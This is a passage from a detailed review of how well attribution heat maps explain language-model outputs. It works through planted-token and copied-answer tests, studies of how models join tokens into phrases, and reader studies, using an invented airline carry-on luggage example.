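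A second measure, the average depth in the ranking needed to find both tokens, shows how badly a method misses the other token. On toxic comments with an ordered pair, two ways of summarising the LSTM's gradient had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but the average depth was 13 tokens for one and 21 for the other. Showing only the top five words would therefore often leave out one of the two planted tokens.

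Scoring tokens by the size of the gradient worked very well on BERT, so a method that scores tokens separately can still find both halves of a pair. But it found only about half of the planted tokens on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success with one model or one simple shortcut may not carry over to another. Each of their results also comes from a single training run.

Even perfect precision wouldn't show that the two tokens work together. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they didn't test any method designed to find interactions.

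### Answers copied from a passage

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) extended known-answer tests from classifiers, which only choose labels, to models that write an answer. *Computational Linguistics* accepted the paper in 2026, and it forms chapter 3 of Sun's thesis.

One test relies on false statements. The researchers first ask a model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answers "Newport" from memory. They then supply a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara and ask again. If the model now answers "Ankara", the word must have come from the passage, so a good explanation should highlight it there. They discard any passage that doesn't contradict the model's original answer.

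Sun and colleagues use four set-ups:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory
- one irrelevant passage that contains a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company based in Santiago
- two passages that contradict the model's memory in different ways, such as Ankara and Calgary
- one irrelevant and one contradictory passage

Each set-up with two passages also has a version with their order swapped. The questions come from four datasets: World Capital and CounterFact, which have short passages, and Fakepedia and ConflictQA, whose passages are roughly ten or more times as long. The five models are GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

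The methods tested were one-word deletion, integrated gradients, attention weights from one part of the model's last layer, and a new method, MechLight. A language model has many attention heads, components that each determine which earlier tokens to draw on. MechLight finds the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's attention weights as the attribution scores.

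One measure averages 1 divided by the copied answer's rank, so 1 is perfect and an answer that always came third would give 0.33. Another measures the share of uncertainty about the answer's source that is removed by knowing the five highest scores within a passage. The possible sources are the passage or memory when there is one passage, and either passage when there are two.

| Method | Rank measure, one contradictory passage | Rank measure, two contradictory passages | Uncertainty removed, one passage | Uncertainty removed, two passages |
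|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 | 0.526 | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.436 | about 9% | lower than deletion |
| One-word deletion | 0.175 | highly variable | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| Attention weights | 0.147 | 0.162 | about 9% | lower than deletion |

MechLight did best overall, but its rank measure of 0.345 is modest for finding a word that the model has just copied. A method could get about the same score by ranking the answer first a third of the time and far down the list otherwise, so the score doesn't mean that the answer usually came third. All the methods did worse with long passages.

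MechLight also has an advantage over the other methods because it is contrastive. It receives the rival answer, which they do not, and selects its head by comparing the two answers. Its choice of head also depends on which answer the model gave, so some of the information its scores give about the source could come from that choice.

Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and attention weights are useless for showing how a model uses a passage. That is too harsh on integrated gradients, which revealed little about the source but was the second-best method at ranking the copied word. Sun and colleagues also calculated it with only 10 steps along the path, and Huang and Chan used 16. The usual minimum is 20, so more steps might have improved the results.

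Attention weights and integrated gradients scored well on Sun and colleagues' own removal tests. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same maps, and a map that does well on removal tests may not show where an answer came from.

The set-up with Ankara and Calgary comes closest to a related-word error, because a map that scores "Calgary" higher when the model answered "Ankara" highlights a word of the right type from the wrong source. No method ranked the correct passage higher in every combination of model and dataset. With long passages, deletion and integrated gradients tended to score the later passage higher, while attention weights and MechLight tended to score the earlier one higher, and swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. The models may be sensitive to position, or the methods may add the bias. Either way, a word like "suitcases" might outrank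 "carry-on luggage" partly because of its position in the prompt.

### What the failed explanations highlighted

Sun and colleagues also examined individual failures. They counted a case as a failure if the model copied its answer from a single contradictory passage and none of the five highest-scored tokens matched that answer. They drew 50 failures at random from each dataset and found three recurring patterns.

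| What the scores favoured | Where it appeared, as a rough share of failures |
|---|---|
| Generic words and punctuation, such as "The" or "Fact:" | a third on World Capital and CounterFact |
| Descriptive words or names near the answer | half on ConflictQA, a third on Fakepedia |
| Words of the question, such as "Who" or "In what country" | half on World Capital and ConflictQA, a quarter on CounterFact and Fakepedia |

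The pattern closest to the related-word error is highlighting descriptive words or names near the answer. In one example, a passage calls Dore Schary a "veteran producer and studio head", and the model gives his name when asked who directed *Act One*. The explanation highlights words around the name but misses the name itself. A reader would learn the passage's topic but not which words supplied the answer, much as "suitcases" shows the topic of the luggage dialogue.

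The resemblance is only partial, because Sun and colleagues define this pattern by position, whereas "suitcases" is related to "carry-on luggage" in meaning and could be several sentences away from it. Some of these failures may also occur because the model mixes information between neighbouring tokens, so that a nearby word contains part of the answer by the time the model uses it.

Highlighting generic words is a different and less misleading problem, because nobody would take "The" for an explanation. Highlighted question words are harder to judge. A model has to know that the question is about a capital before it can copy the right city, so deleting "capital" might change the answer as much as deleting the city would. A map that favours the question could therefore be faithful and still count as a failure. The known answer identifies where the copied word came from, but it doesn't rule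 out that other words mattered as much.

These shares also describe only the failures. Sun and colleagues don't say how often a map failed in this way, so we can't infer from "half on ConflictQA" how common misplaced highlights are in general.

### Phrases that the model paraphrases

The planted pair and the copied answer each test part of the luggage error. The planted pair can expose a method that highlights only half of a phrase, but its invented tokens have no synonyms, so the method has no related word like "suitcases" to highlight by mistake. The copied-answer test does include a plausible wrong answer, because it uses two contradictory passages, but the right answer is usually a single name. When the answer takes several tokens, Sun and colleagues explain only the first and leave open how to combine scores over several. If the model copied "carry-on luggage" and the map highlighted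 only "carry", that test could count it as a success.

The larger difference is that real replies often don't copy anything from the prompt. A model told that a passenger has only carry-on luggage might reply, "That should fit in the overhead locker." The reply depends on the phrase but repeats none of its words, so there is no answer token to look for in the prompt. The reply may also depend on several facts at once, such as the size of the bag and the type of aircraft, whereas Sun and colleagues chose questions in which each answer has one main source.

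For longer responses, they suggest splitting the text into sentences and having another model match each sentence to the passage that best supports it. This would make the test usable on ordinary conversations, but the answer key would be less reliable. We know that "Ankara" came from the passage because the model gave a different answer without it. When a judge links the overhead locker to "carry-on luggage", that shows only that the two fit together in meaning. As with the original luggage map, this is a judgement of plausibility, and the model could have written the same sentence after reading "suitcases".

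## Evidence from inside the model

An attribution map that splits "carry-on luggage" is clearly wrong only if the model combines the words into one unit before using them. Deleting words can't show whether it does, so the evidence has to come from the internal states of open models.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers called an embedding. Every layer updates this list, and the updated list is called a hidden state. Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The hidden state at "carry" is therefore the same whether the next words are "-on luggage" or "the bags", and the model can't combine all the words of the phrase until it reaches "luggage".

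### How early layers join tokens

The clearest evidence concerns single words that the tokenizer splits. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to such pieces inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the hidden state at one position to predict the token there or one nearby, with a separate probe for each combination of layer and distance to the predicted token. They then tested the probes on names in factual prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7B and 5,495 for Llama-3-8B).

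At the last token of a name, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it in the early layers. In "Star Wars", this happened at "Wars" but not at "Star". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the film series. They found the same pattern at the last tokens of about 80,000 words from Wikipedia that were split into multiple tokens.

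They turned this forgetting into a score for any run of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} w(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The weight $w$ is 1 if that token is inside the run and −1 if it comes before the run. A run scores highly if the model loses information about the tokens inside it but not about those just before it. One of the highest scores for Llama-2-7B went to "lower case", two words with one meaning. The sequences for Llama-3-8B included "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

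However, the score is a poor phrase detector. It recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7B and 900 for Llama-3-8B, and it found less than 2% of the split words in those articles. About 45% of the Llama-2-7B sequences were split words or names, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8B. Some of the other sequences may still be real units, since there is no list of what a model treats as a unit to check them against. So a low score for "carry-on luggage" wouldn't show that the model treats its words as separate units.

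"Erasure" may also be too strong, because a linear probe can only read information stored in a simple form. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) had models write out a whole name from the hidden state of its last token, without any context. Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3 reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, so the earlier tokens were often still recoverable, at least in those models. But the paper stresses that models don't generally store the entire name in that hidden state. A name's frequency mattered more than its length in tokens, so a model is probably more likely to have a ready-made unit for a stock phrase than for a rare one.

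*From Tokens to Words* (2024) concludes that assembling words from their pieces is a core process in language models. It describes the result as a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors instead of looking up a single entry, and may store and retrieve the same word at more than one layer. This makes it harder to tell from any one place in the model whether the unit is present.

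A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Activation patching avoids this problem by changing the computation itself. The researcher copies part of the model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on a closely matched input, then checks whether the result changes accordingly. Busigin and Pinter (2026) used this method in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* and traced the joining of English word pieces in Llama-2-7B to a two-stage process at layer 1. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. Joining took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating the numbers that attention compares, and five to ten in models that learn a separate code for each position.

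Busigin and Pinter also built a probe that uses only early layers to judge whether the joining succeeded. Given one success and one failure, it ranks them correctly 94% to 97% of the time, depending on how much context it has. Their probe is for words, but a similar one for phrases would be very useful here.

### From split words to idioms

Unlike a fragment such as "ort", which has little meaning of its own, "piece" and "cake" have meanings that a model has to set aside when it reads "That was a piece of cake". *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared that sentence with "That was a slice of cake" and "That was easy" in Gemma 2-2B, using the cosine similarity between hidden states at the last token, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. By layer 4, the idiom had a similarity of about 0.6 to "That was easy", while the versions with a replaced word stayed below about 0.45. Changing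 "piece" to "slice" barely affects the literal meaning, so the model must have been responding to the particular combination of words.

Gomes then replaced individual attention connections with those from the altered sentence and kept the ones whose replacement noticeably changed the similarity. For "piece of cake", all the important connections between the idiom's tokens were in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 and 4. Most of the computation took place at the last token. Some attention heads were active for many idioms, although the direction within them differed for each idiom. This early processing also made the idiom's tokens attend to one another more strongly in later layers.

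This is good evidence that a small model can treat several ordinary words as a unit. But Gomes chose common idioms, where treating the words as a unit matters most because the meaning doesn't follow from the individual words. Carry-on luggage is a kind of luggage, so a model could represent it by adding "small" and "goes in the cabin" to its usual representation of luggage. "Gold medalists" is more like "carry-on luggage" because its meaning also follows from its words. It appears on Feucht and colleagues' list, but that doesn't show that any later output depended on the two words being joined.

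### Why the first tokens of a phrase are hard to score

Feucht and colleagues explain why meaning tends to gather at the end of a name. When the model reads "Space", it can't yet connect the word with Seattle, because the next word could be "Jam" or "Station" instead of "Needle". Earlier studies found that facts about a name are concentrated at its last token, so *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) uses that token to represent the whole name.

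Suppose a model correctly answers "Seattle" when someone asks which city the Space Needle is in, and we delete "Space" to see how much it mattered. The question is now about the Needle, which could be a sewing tool or a different building. The drop in the probability of "Seattle" measures the difference between two things the phrase might refer to, not how much "Space" contributed by itself, because "Space" by itself had nothing to do with Seattle. The problem is worse for a fragment like "ort", because deleting it leaves a misspelled word and the score depends on how the model interprets that word.

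Attention weights have a different problem. If the state at "luggage" already contains information from "carry-on", later layers can get the whole phrase from that one position. An attention map might then give "luggage" 60% of the weight and "carry" 2%. The map would show the model's attention accurately but mislead anyone who read it as a ranking of words by importance. This may affect Grad-ELLM and MechLight, which both rely on attention weights. Deletion and integrated gradients are less prone to this problem because changing "carry" also changes the state at "luggage".

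A model can identify a phrase's meaning before its last token. Feucht and colleagues point out that after "The E-iff", a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower. "Carry-on" is nearly as strong a clue, so the model could have identified much of the phrase's meaning at "on", before "luggage". We therefore can't assume that a high score on the last token represents the whole phrase, or that a low one means the phrase didn't matter.

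*On Entity Identification in Language Models* gives the model each sentence twice and takes the hidden state from the second copy, so that it can reflect words that come later in the sentence. Phrases also repeat in ordinary conversations. If someone mentions carry-on luggage twice, the second "carry" can draw on the earlier "luggage", and the two occurrences may get quite different scores.

### Tracing a wrong answer through the layers

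Most of this work uses short sentences chosen for the purpose. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, instead studied mistakes that models made on four standard benchmarks. They asked why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one and traced the difference between the two logits back through the layers. Their method, AttnLRP, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and repeatedly divides it among the states that produced it. The relevance of token $i$ at layer $l$ is approximately

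$$R_l^{(i)} \approx \sum_k h_{l,k}^{(i)}\,\frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}})}{\partial h_{l,k}^{(i)}}$$

where $h_{l,k}^{(i)}$ is the $k$-th number in the hidden state, $z$ is a logit, and AttnLRP modifies how the gradient passes through some parts of the network. Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the right one. At the bottom layer, this gives a heat map of the input. Tan and colleagues also calculated how much relevance passes from each state to the states in the next layer, which gives an attribution graph with a node for every token at every layer.

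The benchmarks were IFEval (following instructions), MATH, EvalPlus (writing code) and GAIA2 (long tasks with software tools). Most of the failures came from Qwen3-0.6B, and those on GAIA2 came from Qwen3-4B. Of 57 failures analysed from the first three benchmarks, 34 (60%) had a visible explanation in the input heat map. The graph explained only some of the other 23 (40%).

An earlier round of labelling gives an idea of how many failures remained unexplained:

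| Benchmark | Failures labelled | Explained by the heat map or the graph | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 (14%) |
| EvalPlus | 19 | 12 (63%) | 7 (37%) |
| MATH | 16 | 5 (31%) | 11 (69%) |

Across the three benchmarks, 21 of 56 failures (38%) had no explanation in either the map or the graph. The annotators hadn't yet agreed on their definitions in that round, so we can't subtract this figure from the 40% to find the share that only the graph explained. Their agreement on the categories was 71% for IFEval and about half for the other two. After they discussed the definitions, it rose to 88% on a set of EvalPlus cases. Whether an explanation is "visible" is evidently a matter of judgement, and annotators could count a plausible map as an explanation even if it isn't faithful.

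The arithmetic failures show why a graph of tokens sometimes isn't enough. In one failure, the model had to continue from $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and preferred the digit 0 to 1. The calculation happens within the hidden states, and a single relevance score per state doesn't show it.

Tan and colleagues found that, among the failures with an explanation, too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. On 20 IFEval failures, it accounted for 70% by itself and another 25% in combination with too much weight on irrelevant tokens. In one example, the user asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had negative relevance, as it did in Qwen3-4B, but it didn't in Qwen3-0.6B.

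This may be a case of a model missing part of a phrase. The instruction depends on "not allowed" and "commas" together, and a model that responded to "commas" alone might become more likely to write one. "Too little weight" may be the wrong description, since Tan and colleagues report elsewhere that AttnLRP gave high importance to both on this prompt. The two findings would be consistent if those words had made a comma more likely. A map that showed them as separate fragments would then accurately reflect the model's failure to combine them.

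The choice of method still matters, because on the same prompt plain gradients scored words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest. Tan and colleagues tested both methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The result reasonably supports AttnLRP's high scores, but the diagnosis that the model gave the instruction too little weight depends on the low ones. That diagnosis could be tested by strengthening the neglected instruction, perhaps by repeating it, and checking whether the error goes away.

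### Relevance that gathers at one token

One of the IFEval failures shows relevance from several words gathering at a single token. The prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, in double angular brackets such as <<American Tonic>>, and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. Qwen3-0.6B had already repeated enough of the request and should have continued with "<<". Instead it wrote "First", whose logit was 5.25 higher than that of "<<", making it about 190 times as likely. The heat map helped little, because "First" in the prompt had a large positive score while "<<" and "brackets" had large negative ones.

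In the graph, the two competing tokens, "<<" and "First", gained relevance at similar rates until layer 16. At that layer, the size of the relevance at "<<" jumped from 6.72 to 14.0, partly because it gathered relevance from the earlier words "brackets such as", and "<<" briefly moved ahead. But "First" then made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" made two, at layers 22 and 24, and "First" won even though it was the wrong token.

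So the instruction about brackets did influence the model. That influence collected at one token and was then outweighed by a competing influence, which a list of word scores could hardly have shown. This differs somewhat from the joining that Gomes found. "Brackets such as" isn't a unit of meaning, and layer 16 is past the middle of this 28-layer model, whereas the idiom came together in the first few layers of Gemma. A later token can evidently gather information from loosely connected words as well as from a phrase, so gathering alone doesn't prove that the model has formed a unit.

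Tan and colleagues kept only failures where they could identify the first wrong token and find a replacement that corrected the answer. This left 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Errors that take several tokens to fix are therefore likely to be under-represented, including some of the phrase errors that matter most here. Tan and colleagues note that multi-step failures may need attribution over whole phrases or reasoning steps. The models that generated the failures were also very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may fail for other reasons.

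### Internal features can be too broad

Hidden states mix many kinds of information, so other researchers divide them into features, patterns of activity that ideally each represent one thing. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used about 2.5 million such features for Gemma-2-2B. These come from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate parts of the model with only a few features active at once. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the attribution graph had 1,182 features. Birardi and Paulo grouped 458 of them under labels such as "Texas" and "capital", by which tokens activated them in a few related prompts.

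They tested the labels by swapping one group of features for another. On a question about Vermont, for example, they suppressed the Vermont features, amplified the Kansas ones and checked whether the model named the capital of Kansas. Swaps worked for 73% of pairs of US states, 78% for book characters, 42% for products and 19% for paintings, while random features in the same layers worked for at most 8%. These are best-case figures because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for a suitable strength. With all three groups at the default strength, swaps worked for 31.5% of state pairs.

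Some of the failures look like related-word errors inside the model. In the Kansas swap, the model answered "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Changing the strength of the swap didn't help, and Birardi and Paulo suspect that the features they had labelled "Kansas" represented Kansas cities in general. In another swap, they amplified the features for the company Oculus, hoping to get its founder's name, but the model gave about 55% probability to "Rift", the company's headset, and almost none to the founder's first name. The "company" features seem to have represented the product.

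A graph can therefore show the right features with misleading labels. A feature labelled "carry-on luggage" might respond to any kind of baggage, and its high relevance would look like proof that the model had understood the phrase. Birardi and Paulo present their explanations of individual cases as hypotheses because they picked the most striking successes and failures. Amplifying features also puts the model in states it may never reach on its own, so "Hutchinson" could partly be a side effect of the intervention.

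The graph is an approximation. In the Dallas example, only 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the labelled groups, though this was more than the 30% for a version built by hand. These graphs also hold attention fixed at its values for the original prompt. In Gomes's experiments, attention brought the words of an idiom together, so a graph of this kind can't explain how the words of a phrase were joined.

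## What readers take from highlighted words

Tests on the model can't show whether a flawed heat map misleads readers. Someone who sees only "carry" highlighted in "carry-on luggage" may take in the whole phrase without noticing, because the unhighlighted words are right next to it. The same person might see "suitcases" highlighted and wrongly conclude that the reply was about checked bags. The reader studies below bear on both possibilities, but none measured either one directly.

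### Guessing the reply from a fifth of the prompt

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG with human readers as well as with removal tests. They took 200 conversations with prompts of at least ten tokens and showed paid online workers only the top-scored 20% of each prompt, with blanks in place of the rest. In the instructions, for example, "What would the roses cost me?" became "__roses cost __". The workers picked the best reply from four candidates and rated their confidence. One candidate was the real reply, two came from other conversations, and one came from another turn of the same conversation. Three workers judged each conversation for each method, for a total of 600 answers per method.

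| Method that chose the words | Correct replies | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Its Shapley counterpart | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Random words | 36.15% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |

Guessing would give 25%, so even a random fifth of the prompt helped somewhat. Tuan and colleagues call LERG_S's lead over its Shapley counterpart significant, but it is about 14 answers in 600. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 3 points, which is larger than the lead. The lead of almost ten points over LIME is much more reliable.

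A map that highlights only related words can score well on this task because those words reveal the topic. Suppose a traveller asks about carry-on luggage and the worker sees only "suitcases" and "bags". The worker can still rule out a reply about a birthday party or the price of roses, and two of the three wrong candidates came from other conversations. A worker who always recognised the topic, but used it only to eliminate those two, would be right half the time, only six points below LERG_S. Real workers won't always have recognised the topic, so some words must have helped in other ways, perhaps by showing that the prompt was a question. But the task can't detect the carry-on luggage error, because the wrong baggage words would usually lead to the same choice as the right ones. To detect it, the wrong candidates would need to be about baggage too, such as a reply that only makes sense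 for a suitcase in the hold.

The 20% limit could also break up phrases by itself. For a ten-token prompt, it allows only two tokens, too few for all of "carry-on luggage". The workers were trying to identify the human-written reply, so their accuracy measures how informative the words were to them, which may differ from how much the words influenced the model.

### How a neighbour's colour changes a word

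A normal heat map shows the whole prompt, so readers see each highlighted word beside its neighbours. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether those neighbours change how important a word looks. They showed people 150 coloured sentences from Wikipedia and told them a model was deciding whether each one was a fact. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model.

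In one experiment, 64 people saw colours assigned at random. These colours contained no information about any model, so any effect of a neighbouring word's colour on a rating had to come from the reader. In the other experiment, 36 people saw SHAP values from a real model.

The study's multi-word units were pairs of adjacent words that met two conditions. The pair had to be one of the smallest multi-word branches in the sentence's grammatical tree, like "highly developed" or "such as". It also had to rank in roughly the top eighth of pairs by the squared correlation between the two words, which measures how strongly they occur together. One of the study's examples of a high-scoring pair is "ice hockey".

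Jacovi and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allowed for the word's own colour, its length and differences between raters. With random colours, a moderately coloured word looked more important if the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same unit. In "New York", a dark "New" would make "York" look more important than its own colour implied. A darker neighbour outside the unit made the word look less important, and a paler one made it look more important.

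This suggests that when only part of a phrase is highlighted, readers attribute some of that importance to the rest of the phrase. But they did so even when the colours were random, so this is a reading habit and not evidence of whether the model combined the words. The opposite effect could make a related-word error worse, because a strongly coloured "suitcases" surrounded by pale, unrelated words might look even more important than its score indicates.

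Both predictions are uncertain, because the two experiments gave different results about direction. With SHAP values, the effects within a unit came from the word on the right, which pulled the ratings of pale words towards its own colour and pushed those of medium-coloured words away. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP values for nearby words depend on one another, whereas random colours don't. In the random-colour experiment, a word's own colour was by far the strongest predictor of its rating, and the effect within units only just reached significance (p = 0.038). Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. Nobody asked the participants how they thought the model interpreted a phrase, so the ratings don't show whether a reader who sees "luggage" highlighted thinks of "carry-on luggage".

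### What readers fill in

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand behaviour in terms of what caused it, how the actor interpreted that cause, and what would have happened otherwise. Feature attribution gives only the cause, in the form of highlighted words. Even readers who see every colour correctly have to guess the interpretation and the alternative, and they may guess wrong.

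In one example, a model labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader might take the word as a nationality and assume that replacing it with "Indian" would have changed the model's response. Another might take it as a type of food and think of "fish" as the alternative. The same highlighting could therefore lead the two readers to expect different things from the model.

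An incomplete phrase leaves the same choice open. If only "luggage" is highlighted, a reader whose alternative is "checked luggage" will take it as short for "carry-on luggage", while one whose alternative is "a coat" will take it as baggage in general. Whether the missing word does any harm depends on whether the reader's guess matches what the model used. A related word is probably riskier, because most people could think of a reason why suitcases would matter to a question about baggage, and they would find no sign of the mistake in the map.

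Explanations that name a concept also leave something out, which is what in the input led the model to that concept. When a model classifies a photo of a cat and the explanation names "whiskers", readers naturally assume that the cat's whiskers were responsible, but the model might have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. The labels that researchers give to a model's internal features can mislead readers in the same way.

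Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's understanding doesn't conflict with anything else the model does. On this view, faithfulness helps but isn't necessary. This standard is weak for phrase errors, because a reader who never tries "checked luggage" will never find the conflict. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the result depends on how thoroughly the reader looks for conflicts, and they recommend letting readers question the model interactively. They reason about an imagined reader and didn't test these misreadings on people.

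### Which explanation people prefer

The study of CafGa, the tool that lets users define their own units, had two phases. In the first, ten participants, six with machine learning experience, made explanations for five kinds of task, including answering questions, judging reviews and finding errors in prompts. In the second, four experts compared ten groups of three explanations, one each from a participant, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the one in each group that best informed them of the model's "decision logic and correctness".

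Boyle and colleagues report that the experts chose the participants' explanations 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The percentages for each task are consistent with 36 choices in total, 23 of them for the participants' explanations. The experts chose the participants' explanations most often, 75% of the time, on questions that require combining several facts. On prompts with errors, the participants' explanations tied with PartitionSHAP's at 50% each. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. With only four judges, one person's taste could noticeably change the result.

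The experts had no independent record of the model's decision logic to check the explanations against, so they were judging how plausible each one was as a description of that logic. This favours units drawn by people, because a participant who thinks "signature and only dish" matters will make it a unit, and an expert who reads the same text will probably agree that it looks like a reason.

The survey after the first phase is another reason not to rely on impressions. The four novices rated CafGa lower for ease of use than the experienced participants did (3.0 against 5.0 out of 7) but slightly higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8), and nobody tested whether they had understood it correctly.

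### Predicting what the model will do

Sun distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps someone achieve a goal. One way to measure utility is to ask people to predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation, because their predictions can be checked against what the model does.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 people. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without and then with an explanation written by GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, far more than the gain in accuracy would justify, though some of that rise might come from considering the question a second time.

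These explanations were sentences, so the result applies to heat maps only by analogy. In one failure, an explanation of how dangerous a mail carrier's job is compared it with more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A highlighted "suitcases" could mislead in a similar way, because it is on topic and sounds like a reason.

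Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, as many researchers now do to save money. On the questions that people had answered, human and model yes-or-no predictions matched only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised the models' accuracy by an average of 15 to 32 points, depending on the model and the type of explanation, compared with 2 points for people. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models could decline to guess and their averages cover more explanations. But the gap is large enough that we shouldn't assume a model's gain would carry over to people.

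This matters for the most relevant experiment on broken phrases, because a model made all the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned MExGen's attributions into short statements about which sentence or token mattered most. GPT-5-mini then used these statements to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

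| What the explanation named | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The top sentence and its top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Some of the tokens were fragments of phrases. For the answer "Arthur Woolf", the token was "Arthur", and for "pseudo-sciences", it was "pseudo". Adding a token like this to the top sentence gave a smaller gain than the sentence alone, perhaps because the fragment interfered with GPT-5-mini's predictions. But when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, the gain was only 3.9 points with or without the token, so the interference may be specific to one predictor.

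The comparison also puts single tokens at a disadvantage. According to the published prompts, the predictor was given both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. A whole sentence therefore added new information, possibly including the answer to the second question. A randomly chosen sentence helped less (4.5 points for Llama), so MExGen was picking useful sentences. But those sentences could have helped answer the question without revealing anything about how Llama worked. "Arthur" added nothing, because the predictor had already been given "Arthur Woolf". A person looking at a heat map would have the passage in view and could complete the name.

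In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only the task description and class names, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, presumably because both models make the same mistakes on some texts. Adding explanations, including LIME's word scores, helped most of the predictors very little. A small gain in such a test might mean that the explanation was poor, or that the predictor hardly used it.

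Hiding the class names stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1" and tested an explanation that only gave the real class name. It beat every other concept-based explanation they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They didn't run this check on highlighted words, but a related word could probably have the same effect. If "Class_1" stood for travel, "suitcases" would reveal that as easily as "carry-on luggage", and the test would give the wrong highlight a good score.

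## How to diagnose a suspect explanation

Someone who doubts a heat map can work through six checks that combine the calculations and experiments above. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

In this invented example, a traveller writes to an airline's chatbot, "I've just bought new suitcases, but for this trip I only have carry-on luggage. Do I need to stop at the bag drop?" The chatbot replies, "No, you can go straight to security." An attribution heat map gives "suitcases" a score of 1.5, "luggage" 1.4 and "carry-on" 0.6. The reply is correct, but the map makes the new suitcases look like the main reason for it.

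### Step 1: State what the scores explain

The tool explained the log-probability of the whole reply. Of the 1.5 attributed to "suitcases", 1.0 comes from the reply token "security", because any baggage word makes talk of airports more likely. The airline only wants to know why the chatbot said "No", so a better quantity to explain is $\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$. On the full prompt, this difference is 1.6, which means "No" is about five times as likely as "Yes".

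This choice also removes the prefix problem, since "No" is the first token of the reply. Because the chatbot wrote the reply itself, the scores describe something the model tends to write. In the luggage dialogue, Tuan and colleagues explained a reply written by a human.

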